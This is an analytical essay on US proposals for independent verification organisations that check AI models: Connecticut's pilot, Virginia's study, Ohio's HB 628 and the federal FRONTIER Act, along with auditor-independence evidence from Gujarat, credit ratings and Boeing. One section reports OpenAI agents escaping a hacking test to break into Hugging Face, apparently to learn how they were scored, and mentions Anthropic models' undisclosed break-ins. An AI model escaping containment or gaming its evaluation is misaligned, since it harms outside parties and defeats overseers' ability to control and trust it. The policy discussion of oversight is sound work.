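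The act lists broad kinds of harm, such as personal injury and data privacy harms, and leaves each applicant to propose how much risk is acceptable. This differs somewhat from how Hadfield described the pilot in a Fathom press release, where she praised it as a scheme in which "government sets the safety outcomes" and licensed experts check them. The department can turn down a weak proposal, but it could also approve five IVOs with five different limits for dangerous medical advice. That variety might be useful in an experiment, but it would also let a developer choose the most lenient limit the department had accepted.

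The department has to run the pilot "within available appropriations", and the act doesn't let it charge IVOs a fee. The quality of its reviews will therefore depend on how much money the legislature gives it.

### How a model or an IVO loses approval

Verification has no fixed term. Each IVO writes its own procedures for suspending or revoking it, and must reassess a model after a "material change" to the training data, the intended use or the setting where people use it. The act doesn't define "material". Because models change so often, a strict reading would require constant reassessment. Under a loose reading, a model could keep its certificate after changing into a version the IVO has never tested.

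The Commissioner of Consumer Protection can suspend or remove an IVO that breaks the pilot's rules, lacks independence or uses an ineffective or misleading process. The commissioner can also do so when a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. This is fairer than punishing an IVO for any accident, because even good testers will miss some faults. But the department then has to work out what was wrong with the tests, although the commissioner can also remove an IVO simply because keeping it wouldn't be in the public interest.

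### What the certificate does in court

The certificate is admissible as evidence in some private lawsuits, but the act doesn't create a presumption that the developer was careful. In the earlier example, a patient suffered kidney damage after a chatbot gave wrong advice about medicines, and the chatbot's developer had ignored its testers' report. Under the act, a certificate wouldn't entitle that developer to a presumption that it had been careful.

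| Circumstances | Can the developer use its certificate? |
|---|---|
| The state approved the IVO to verify medical advice. | Yes. The jury decides how much it counts. |
| The state approved the IVO only for cyberattacks. | No |
| The developer told the IVO that it knew of no such errors. | Probably not |
| The IVO ordered the developer to fix the errors, and it didn't. | Probably not |
| The attorney general sues over the same advice. | No |

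A developer that acted in a "wilful, wanton or reckless manner" also loses the benefit. The patient's lawyers would argue that releasing the model despite the testers' report was reckless, so the judge might have to consider one of the main disputes in the case before the jury could hear about the certificate.

The table includes the word "probably" because the act is oddly drafted. For developers that misbehave, the whole rule on evidence stops applying, including the part that keeps certificates out of cases brought by the state. Read literally, this would leave those developers under the ordinary law of evidence, and a court might still admit their certificates. Legislators presumably meant to stop such developers from using their certificates.

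Connecticut's clause is stronger than California's in that it covers proof that a model passed, while California's refers only to an audit. It is narrower in other respects. Certificates are admissible "solely" in suits over personal injury or property damage. An IVO can verify that a model protects private data, but the developer apparently couldn't show the certificate to a jury in a privacy suit that involved neither kind of harm. The same problem could arise in a suit over money lost to fraud. A developer that had hired an ordinary auditor outside the pilot could at least ask the court to admit the auditor's report.

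The legal reward is also tiny. Connecticut has about 1% of the American population, so a developer that expects to pay $20 million a year in liability might expect to pay $200,000 of it there. If a certificate reduced that by 10%, it would save the developer $20,000 a year, so developers will need other reasons to join.

### Virginia's licensing bill becomes a study

Virginia started with a more detailed plan. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), introduced in January by Senator Angelia Williams Graves, would have made the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) the licensing authority. Applicants would have proposed acceptable levels of risk and metrics, under a provision worded much like Connecticut's later one. VITA would have licensed each IVO only for the risks that its plan handled adequately. It would also have charged fees to cover its own costs and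 published redacted versions of the IVOs' annual reports, including lists of verified systems.

The bill was harsher on IVOs than Connecticut's pilot was. VITA would have had to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified caused material harm of the relevant kind, whether or not the IVO's methods were at fault. The only exception was if VITA decided that the public interest required giving the IVO a chance to fix the problem. An IVO that verified 50 models would have run a much greater risk of losing its licence under this rule than one that verified two. The bill offered developers no legal benefit for hiring an IVO.

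On 4 February the Virginia Senate's finance committee proposed replacing all this with a study. The House continued work on its own version, sponsored by Delegate Cliff Hayes, for a little longer. A February draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) made licensing optional for VITA and stated that no developer had to seek verification. It sensibly let an IVO adopt a new testing method at once and gave VITA 180 days to reject it. Its immunity from lawsuits was for the state and its officials. VITA could also have accepted private donations to run the scheme, and the text didn't exclude donations from AI companies.

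The Senate then turned this bill into the same study. The two bills passed by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed them in April. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* asks the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a body of state legislators, to consider:

1. the nature and size of the risks from AI used in Virginia
2. whether measurable metrics exist for those risks
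3. existing standards for reducing them
4. how people currently judge whether such measures work
5. what other states do to assess AI
6. what an IVO scheme would cost.

If the commission recommends a scheme, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and whether VITA or another agency could manage it. The act also requires the commission to examine whether good metrics exist, which is particularly important because the original bill would have required every applicant to supply them.

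The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026, but no published copy could be found. The Virginia General Assembly's register of reports describes what the report must cover but gives no findings. In May, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026), a packet of meeting papers, mentioned plans to hire a university to support the research. The commission's August agenda didn't include the subject, and its last scheduled meeting of the year was three days after the deadline. Hayes, one of the plan's sponsors, chairs the commission that will judge it.

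VITA has about 350 staff, who look after the state's computers, cybersecurity and technology contracts. In October a state watchdog found that VITA's rules on AI were unclear and that it had no guidance on assessing AI risks, as Mirshahi (2026) reported in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*. The agency would therefore struggle to judge whether an IVO's tests for cyberattacks were any good. Hayes nevertheless expects Virginia to regulate AI in 2027, according to Kutner (2026) in *Delegate*.

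### Ohio's HB 628

Ohio's HB 628, which Representative Ty Mathews introduced in December 2025, would create a full licensing scheme with a larger legal benefit. The attorney general would license IVOs with help from an advisory council (Maisva, 2026, *Bill Analysis*), and verified companies would get a rebuttable presumption in court. This presumption is weaker than the affirmative defence that Ohio already gives companies with good cybersecurity programmes, but a company with a certificate could more easily prove that it qualified.

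If the developer's $20 million in expected liability is divided among the states by population, about $700,000 of it would arise in Ohio. A presumption that halved Ohio's share would save the developer $350,000 a year. That is far more than Connecticut's certificate would save, but still small compared with a certification cost of several million dollars.

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists six witnesses in favour and no opponents at the March 2026 committee hearings. The supporters were Mathews, Hadfield, and speakers from Fathom, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Wadhwani AI Center and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. Business groups disagree about IVOs, since California's Chamber of Commerce had opposed SB 813 even when that bill offered a liability shield.

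Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute testified as an "interested party". Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance*, a machine-written summary of the hearing, reports that he saw promise in the voluntary approach but warned that it could become compulsory in practice if courts or large customers began treating a lack of verification as carelessness. Outside the hearings, the Libertarian Party of Ohio objected to the bill as government regulation in *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*.

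No lawyers' group or organisation for injured people testified, although such groups had led the campaign against California's shield. The friendly hearings are therefore weak evidence that the presumption would survive serious opposition. The House had recorded no further hearing by September, and the bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the session ends this year.

### Why legislators chose pilots and studies

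Money was probably a major reason. A finance committee stopped Virginia's licensing scheme, and the resulting act calls for an estimate of what a scheme would cost. California had also dropped its expensive commission. Murphy (2026) notes in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* that Ohio's attorney general would have to pay for writing rules, processing applications and supervising IVOs. Fees could eventually cover some of this, but a state has to hire experts before it knows whether anyone will apply.

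Legislators also had little evidence to go on, since no state had licensed an IVO. A pilot with an end date is easier to support than a permanent programme. In Fathom's press release, Representative David Rutigliano, the senior minority-party House member on Connecticut's General Law Committee, described the state's approach as "a light regulatory touch". SB 5 passed by 32 votes to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House. The pilot also let legislators postpone the argument over liability that had dominated the debate in California, when Congress might displace state schemes anyway.

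An experiment with a small reward may attract few developers. If only two join, legislators won't know whether verification is a bad idea or the reward was too small.

### What a pilot would have to measure

Connecticut's department must evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, 15 months after it begins. If the department takes six months to approve the first IVOs and the IVOs take three months to verify the first models, the evaluation will cover only about six months after those models are verified. The act doesn't schedule a second evaluation, though the pilot runs for another 27 months.

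The Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut will choose the criteria. The act suggests looking at how many companies took part, the effect on innovation and whether the pilot met its targets for reducing harm. High participation wouldn't show that the certificate made anyone safer. The targets are more useful, but IVOs will have proposed them and will supply much of the data.

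Counting injuries over so short a time wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose that bad medical advice from chatbots seriously injures 12 people in Connecticut in the year before the pilot and 6 in its first year. Even if the risk hadn't changed, chance would produce a fall that large about one time in eight. Doctors may also fail to record that a chatbot was involved.

Direct tests would be much more informative. Department staff could pose as patients and ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about medicines before verification, then 1,000 new ones six months later. A fall from 40 dangerous answers to 20 would be hard to attribute to chance, which would produce a drop that large less than one time in a hundred.

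But models improve even without verification, so the staff would have to test unverified chatbots on the same dates. If those went from 40 dangerous answers to 30, verification might explain only half of the verified chatbot's improvement. Detecting a difference that small would take closer to 10,000 questions per chatbot in each round, which the staff could ask cheaply using software. The questions would also have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass.

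Careful developers may be the most likely to volunteer, and they might have improved without an IVO. If more developers applied than the IVOs could handle at once, the department could choose the first group by lot and compare it with those still waiting. The comparison would work well with dozens of small companies but not with three large ones.

The department should also test the IVOs. It could give them all the same model with ten known faults and see how many each one found. An IVO that found only three would probably be incompetent or lenient, and the department would learn this without waiting for an accident. The department would also need records of each fault that IVOs found in real models, whether the developer already knew about it and how long the repair took. It would need to know how many models failed too, because customers would learn very little from a certificate that every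 model received.

Connecticut's act lets the commissioner decide what data IVOs must share, so the commissioner can require much of this information from them. Testing unverified chatbots and building a faulty model would need money that the act doesn't provide. The effect of certificates on lawsuits will take longer to measure, because most suits over injuries in 2028 will still be unresolved when the institute reports to legislators in January 2029.

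## The FRONTIER Act: compulsory outside verification

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill before Congress, would require the largest AI developers to hire an IVO. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Scott Franklin, Scott Peters, Erin Houchin and Suhas Subramanyam. The six had released a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. The bill would give developers no protection from lawsuits, but it would replace some state laws with a single national rule.

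### Which developers it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later rounds of training, so it should cover the reasoning models that Ball thought older thresholds would miss. A company's other duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

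| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model, and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Register, publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

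Companies in the higher tiers also have the duties of the lower tiers. An auditor would therefore check whether a very large developer keeps its promises, and an IVO would check whether those promises are adequate.

The government could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that model.

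An IVO deals only with catastrophes, which the bill defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped with a weapon, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An IVO could ignore the bad medical advice in the earlier example, because each patient's injury is a separate and much smaller incident.

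### What an IVO would do

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. Applicants would propose their own tests and metrics, as they do in Connecticut. Before licensing an applicant, the under secretary would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Each developer would then choose and hire an IVO, an arrangement that Weil opposes.

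Congress would set the goal itself, requiring an IVO to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very loose, though Fathom praises it for being single and public. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and gives it a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Another IVO might fail the same model because it puts the chance at 10%, for an expected loss of $100 billion. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to show which IVO is right. The under secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, which could reduce such differences.

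The IVO would report at least every six months, in this order:

1. It sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get awkward findings removed.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will fix any faults.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those fixes are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publishes the report with sensitive details removed.

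If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report that within seven days too. This suits models that change every week much better than the yearly audits in Ball's plan. The developer must give the IVO access to its staff, systems and unredacted records, and the IVO must disclose any important limits on that access.

The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete, if it loses its independence, or if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. An IVO can avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored. The June draft did not include this exception. The exception gives IVOs a strong reason to put criticism in writing, even when their client would rather they didn't. It may also encourage them to list every weakness they can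 think of, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

### When a developer ignores its IVO

A developer that refuses to hire an IVO, denies it access or doesn't publish its report would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is about a fifth of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the top tier but less than 1% for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

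The bill is much weaker once the IVO has reported. The developer has to describe the fixes it has made or intends to make, but the list of punishable violations doesn't include failing to make them. The under secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory, and they might fill this gap. If they don't, the developer could publish a report calling its safeguards inadequate and continue selling the model.

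The government can step in more forcefully only when a catastrophe is "present or impending". An IVO that finds such a danger must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, then issue renewable orders of up to 90 days. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

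Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. This seems right. A power to order a specific repair within 60 days, for example, would be useful for the many faults that are serious without being emergencies. The bill instead makes emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

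### No liability shield for developers

Complying with the bill would give a developer no immunity, affirmative defence or rebuttable presumption. The pensioner and the patient in the earlier examples could sue just as they can now. A published IVO report could sometimes help plaintiffs by showing that the developer knew about a weakness.

The July bill leaves a small doubt about whether state negligence claims survive. The June draft, formally the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expressly preserved remedies under state common law, including negligence. The July bill instead preserves "generally applicable laws" and stops states from enforcing any "other requirement" that puts new obligations on developers in certain areas. American courts have sometimes treated duties enforced through lawsuits as requirements, so a developer might argue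 that a jury can't find it negligent for skipping an audit that federal law didn't demand. The argument would probably fail, since negligence law applies to everyone, but restoring the draft's sentence would remove the doubt.

The bill protects IVOs from liability, whereas Ball's plan protects developers. Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a non-profit with a few dozen staff could hardly risk examining a model that might cause $1 billion in damage. But the bill protects even a grossly negligent IVO, so the threat of losing its licence is almost the only incentive it has to be careful.

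### How compulsion changes the incentives

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government wouldn't need to offer developers a reward for joining. If the developer in the earlier example were in the top tier, it would have to spend $15 million a year on verification or risk penalties of $365 million.

Because the developer keeps its full liability, it still has a reason to take the $3 million precaution. The government doesn't have to weaken that incentive to get developers to join the scheme. A developer also couldn't leave the scheme just before releasing a dangerous model, which was Leicht's main worry about Ball's plan. IVOs could still compete for clients by being lenient, but they would no longer need to be lenient to attract developers into the scheme.

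Congress still has to pass the bill, which is easier if the industry wants it. As an inducement, the bill offers preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. Unlike a liability shield, preemption benefits every developer as soon as the bill becomes law, and a developer that later performs badly can't lose it. Preemption may therefore help win support for the rules, but it gives developers no reason to follow them.

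### A single national rule

The sponsors changed the preemption considerably between June and July, along with several other parts of the draft.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers in the "very large" tier |
| Who licenses IVOs | The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The new under secretary |
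| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Those imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports |
| When the preemption ends | After three years | Never, unless Congress acts |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The draft's IVO requirement would also have lapsed after three years. Since it would have started a year after enactment, developers might have produced only about four rounds of reports before Congress had to renew it.

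Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have preempted a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law would probably survive the July bill, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. The main targets are now the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which are named in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot should also survive, because neither imposes requirements on developers.

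The bill's sponsors argue that one national standard will protect the public without making companies follow 50 sets of rules (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). The direct savings are probably modest. If five states each required a separate $15 million audit, a developer spending $10 billion over three years would pay about 2% of its budget for them. Developers would gain more from knowing that no state could suddenly impose a stricter rule.

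Critics dislike the bill for much the same reason. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum, and called this a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. The July bill partly addresses these objections by still letting states regulate how people use AI, protect children, and apply their consumer and civil rights laws.

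It doesn't answer them fully. The preemption covers every AI developer, while the federal audits apply only to the larger ones. A company that had spent $900 million on AI would need neither an auditor nor an IVO under the bill, and no state could require it to have its catastrophic risks audited. The preemption also has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and wouldn't have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the first suitable one was licensed. Some state duties would therefore end well before federal duties replaced them.

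*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the preemption of state rules does not depend on the federal duties staying in force. A company could challenge the disclosure rules in court, perhaps as a violation of free speech. If it won, the ban on state rules might remain without the federal disclosure rules. The post estimates that one sentence would fix this, and the sponsors have no obvious reason to object.

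In exchange, state attorneys general would gain the option to receive incident and IVO reports and the power to sue developers for violations, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* made the same criticism of the draft, and quoted a statement condemning it as a giveaway to the industry "at the expense of American workers". The draft did include some measures for workers, such as making employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs. The July bill drops all of these, although its narrower preemption leaves states freer to pass their own.

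### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test than to steal the answers.

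The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. The break-in made the bill seem more urgent but didn't produce the IVO scheme, most of which was already in the June draft. Houchin said the break-in was exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

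Others wanted more. Representative Greg Casar called for regular compulsory safety testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), published by the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that companies could run such dangerous tests without any enforceable standard for containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. In August, Subramanyam asked for containment rules in the FRONTIER Act, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

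The bill as introduced requires developers to describe how they stop people stealing or altering their models, but it contains nothing about keeping a model from attacking outsiders during a test. The under secretary could add this to the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It would be better to follow Hadfield's design and require a result, which IVOs would then check. One such result would be that agents under test can't reach outside computers without permission.

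### Would an IVO have caught the problem?

An IVO would at least have had a reason to examine the test environment. OpenAI would surely be in the top tier, and the IVO's assessment has to cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A test environment that lets hundreds of agents escape could plausibly lead to a billion-dollar cyberattack, though this one did far less damage.

If the fault was that OpenAI had no adequate procedure for isolating or monitoring agents, a competent IVO should have noticed when it reviewed the company's safeguards. But if engineers had made a mistake in setting up one test, the IVO could easily have missed it. If the faulty test ran for two weeks and the IVO inspected test environments on one random day every six months, it would have had about a 1 in 13 chance of inspecting while the test was running. Because the bill calls for "ongoing" assessment,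 an IVO might do better by monitoring tests continuously, but it wouldn't be required to.

Even a good inspection might not have been enough, because the IVO could have recommended a fix that OpenAI hadn't yet made.

The reporting rule would have worked more reliably. A frontier developer must report a "loss of control" of a model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, and the bill doesn't exempt tests. The rival Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security halt dangerous models, generally excludes incidents during structured testing. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the act might therefore not apply to the break-in that helped inspire it.

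The 72-hour deadline doesn't help if the developer doesn't know what its models have done. Anthropic didn't know about its models' break-ins until months after they happened. An IVO with access to the company's records might have found them sooner.

The public might still learn very little under the FRONTIER Act, despite Houchin's complaint about closed doors. Developers would report incidents to officials in confidence, and the under secretary would give Congress only anonymous, combined figures once a year. If a developer's model attacked a company, the bill wouldn't require the developer to warn that company.

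### Support and prospects

OpenAI endorsed the bill in September 2026. It had published its own plan for federal rules on 2 June, two days before the sponsors released their draft, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI would have to pay for an IVO, but so would its largest American competitors, and all of them would escape the state laws. Its support shows that it accepts this exchange, which is some evidence that a leading developer will support compulsory verification without a liability shield.

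Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step. One of its larger omissions is funding. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and let it pay technical experts more than ordinary government salaries, according to the draft's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The July bill gives the under secretary no comparable budget or hiring powers, and the only fees it creates pay for the register of developers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a separate Obernolte bill that would authorise funding for the center, but under the July bill the center would no longer license IVOs.

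The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by 9 September. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none had reached the House floor. By December the sponsors had little time left, because bills that haven't passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

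## Who should choose and pay the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, as in most other versions of the idea, each developer would choose and pay its own IVO. Weil objects that this gives IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. If an IVO earns $15 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years, it has $75 million at stake when it decides whether to write a damaging report. A strict report could also put off other developers, so the IVO would be under pressure even if nobody asked it to lie.

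Other industries have relied on professional pride and the fear of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest, with poor results, though these motives might still work for IVOs.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. The board can fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity.

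The system already had several safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

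The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
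- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a pollutant within its legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for soot and dust, when 59% did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network behind the study. The four changes reduced false readings by about 80%.

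Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported higher pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors.

Average pollution from factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The pollution board kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so the others risked little if auditors reported honestly. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the choice.

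The researchers tested the four changes together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, an auditor who was paid a higher fee but not re-checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

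The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the people doing the re-checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

An AI model's risks are much harder to measure than a factory's pollution. A second team with the same instruments can show that a pollution reading was wrong, but two honest IVOs could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could therefore favour its client without falsifying anything, and officials would struggle to prove it. But IVOs would face much more public scrutiny than auditors of textile factories, which should make them more careful about their reputations.

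### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Reputation didn't do enough to restrain the credit rating agencies, which are among the best-known firms in finance. Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate those bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many investments built from risky mortgages.

In one of two studies of the problem that Duflo and colleagues cite, Griffin and Tang (2011) examined how one credit rating agency rated investments built from bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than the team closer to the business side, so the agency apparently had the knowledge to rate them better. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

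Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had the most business at stake. A simple difference in the agencies' methods wouldn't explain that pattern, so it is stronger evidence that payment mattered than a difference in ratings alone would be.

The problem may have outlasted the crisis. In 2024 American insurance regulators published research suggesting that private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than public ones, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* The regulators retracted the research after a backlash from private capital groups and newer rating agencies.

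Boeing's 737 MAX is a more extreme case because the examiners were the company's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' staff do much of its certification work. In October 2018 and March 2019, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two 737 MAX planes, and 346 people died in the crashes.

A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

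One aircraft can't show how often such an arrangement fails, and American flying became much safer over the decades when the FAA delegated this work. An IVO would also be a separate company, but if it earned most of its income from one developer, its staff might feel much the same pressure. In response to the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose for certification work and prohibited interference with them.

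### Remedies, and which ones the AI laws adopt

The AI laws adopt the weaker remedies and leave out the two that most directly stop a client from rewarding leniency.

| Remedy | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No | No |
| Common fund | No | No |
| Fees that can't depend on results | For yearly compliance audits, but not expressly for IVOs | Yes |
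| Re-testing by government | Officials can order another assessment | Not required |
| Limits on staff moving | Left to regulations | Some, for registered auditors |
| Loss of licence or designation | Yes | Yes |

If the government assigned IVOs to developers at random, an IVO could not win more clients by being lenient. Random assignment would be awkward in a small field, because an IVO that understands cyberattacks may know little about biology, and each IVO would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a lot about the client.

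Random assignment would also weaken Hadfield's case for a market, because the inventor of a better test couldn't use it to win customers. Accuracy payments could restore some of the incentive to invent better tests. The government could pay more, or assign more developers, to the IVOs that found the most faults in a test model.

Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the IVOs, much as brokerages' fees support FINRA. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. The cost would be modest for developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. But a fund wouldn't achieve much if developers could still choose which IVO it paid.

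California has adopted a rule that the fees of an independent verification organisation (IVO) can't depend on its results. But an IVO still has a reason to please the developer it is checking, because it wants next year's contract. Credit rating agencies had the same problem. In 2008 New York's attorney general got them to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. That removed one way of rewarding a good rating, but issuers could still take their next bond to another agency.

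**Re-testing.** The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. The bill doesn't require a different IVO to do this, but it should, because few organisations want to find their own mistakes. Random checks would deter leniency better than checks after an accident. If each report had a one-in-five chance of a re-check, as readings did in Gujarat, an IVO that wrote ten reports a year would have an 89% chance of at least one re-check. Developers would have to keep a copy of the exact model the IVO tested for re-testing.

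Permanently banning testers from working for developers would shrink an already small pool of experts, so a pause of a year or so is probably more realistic. The U.S. House of Representatives bill leaves the details to regulations but requires IVOs to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. A senior official must also certify that the IVO has no conflicts of interest.

Gujarat's auditors commonly filed false reports even though they could already lose their certification. The threat of losing a licence does little to deter false reports unless somebody checks them.

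The bill would at least make the problem easier to see by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are of the AI industry.

Honest reports may not change what developers do. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a related trial in which officials more than doubled government inspections of factories in Gujarat. The inspected factories received more citations but no significant increase in costly penalties, and preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because it sets no clear penalty for a developer that ignores its IVO's recommendations.

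### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. A developer would still pay the company that assesses it, but that company would be its insurer, which would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger.

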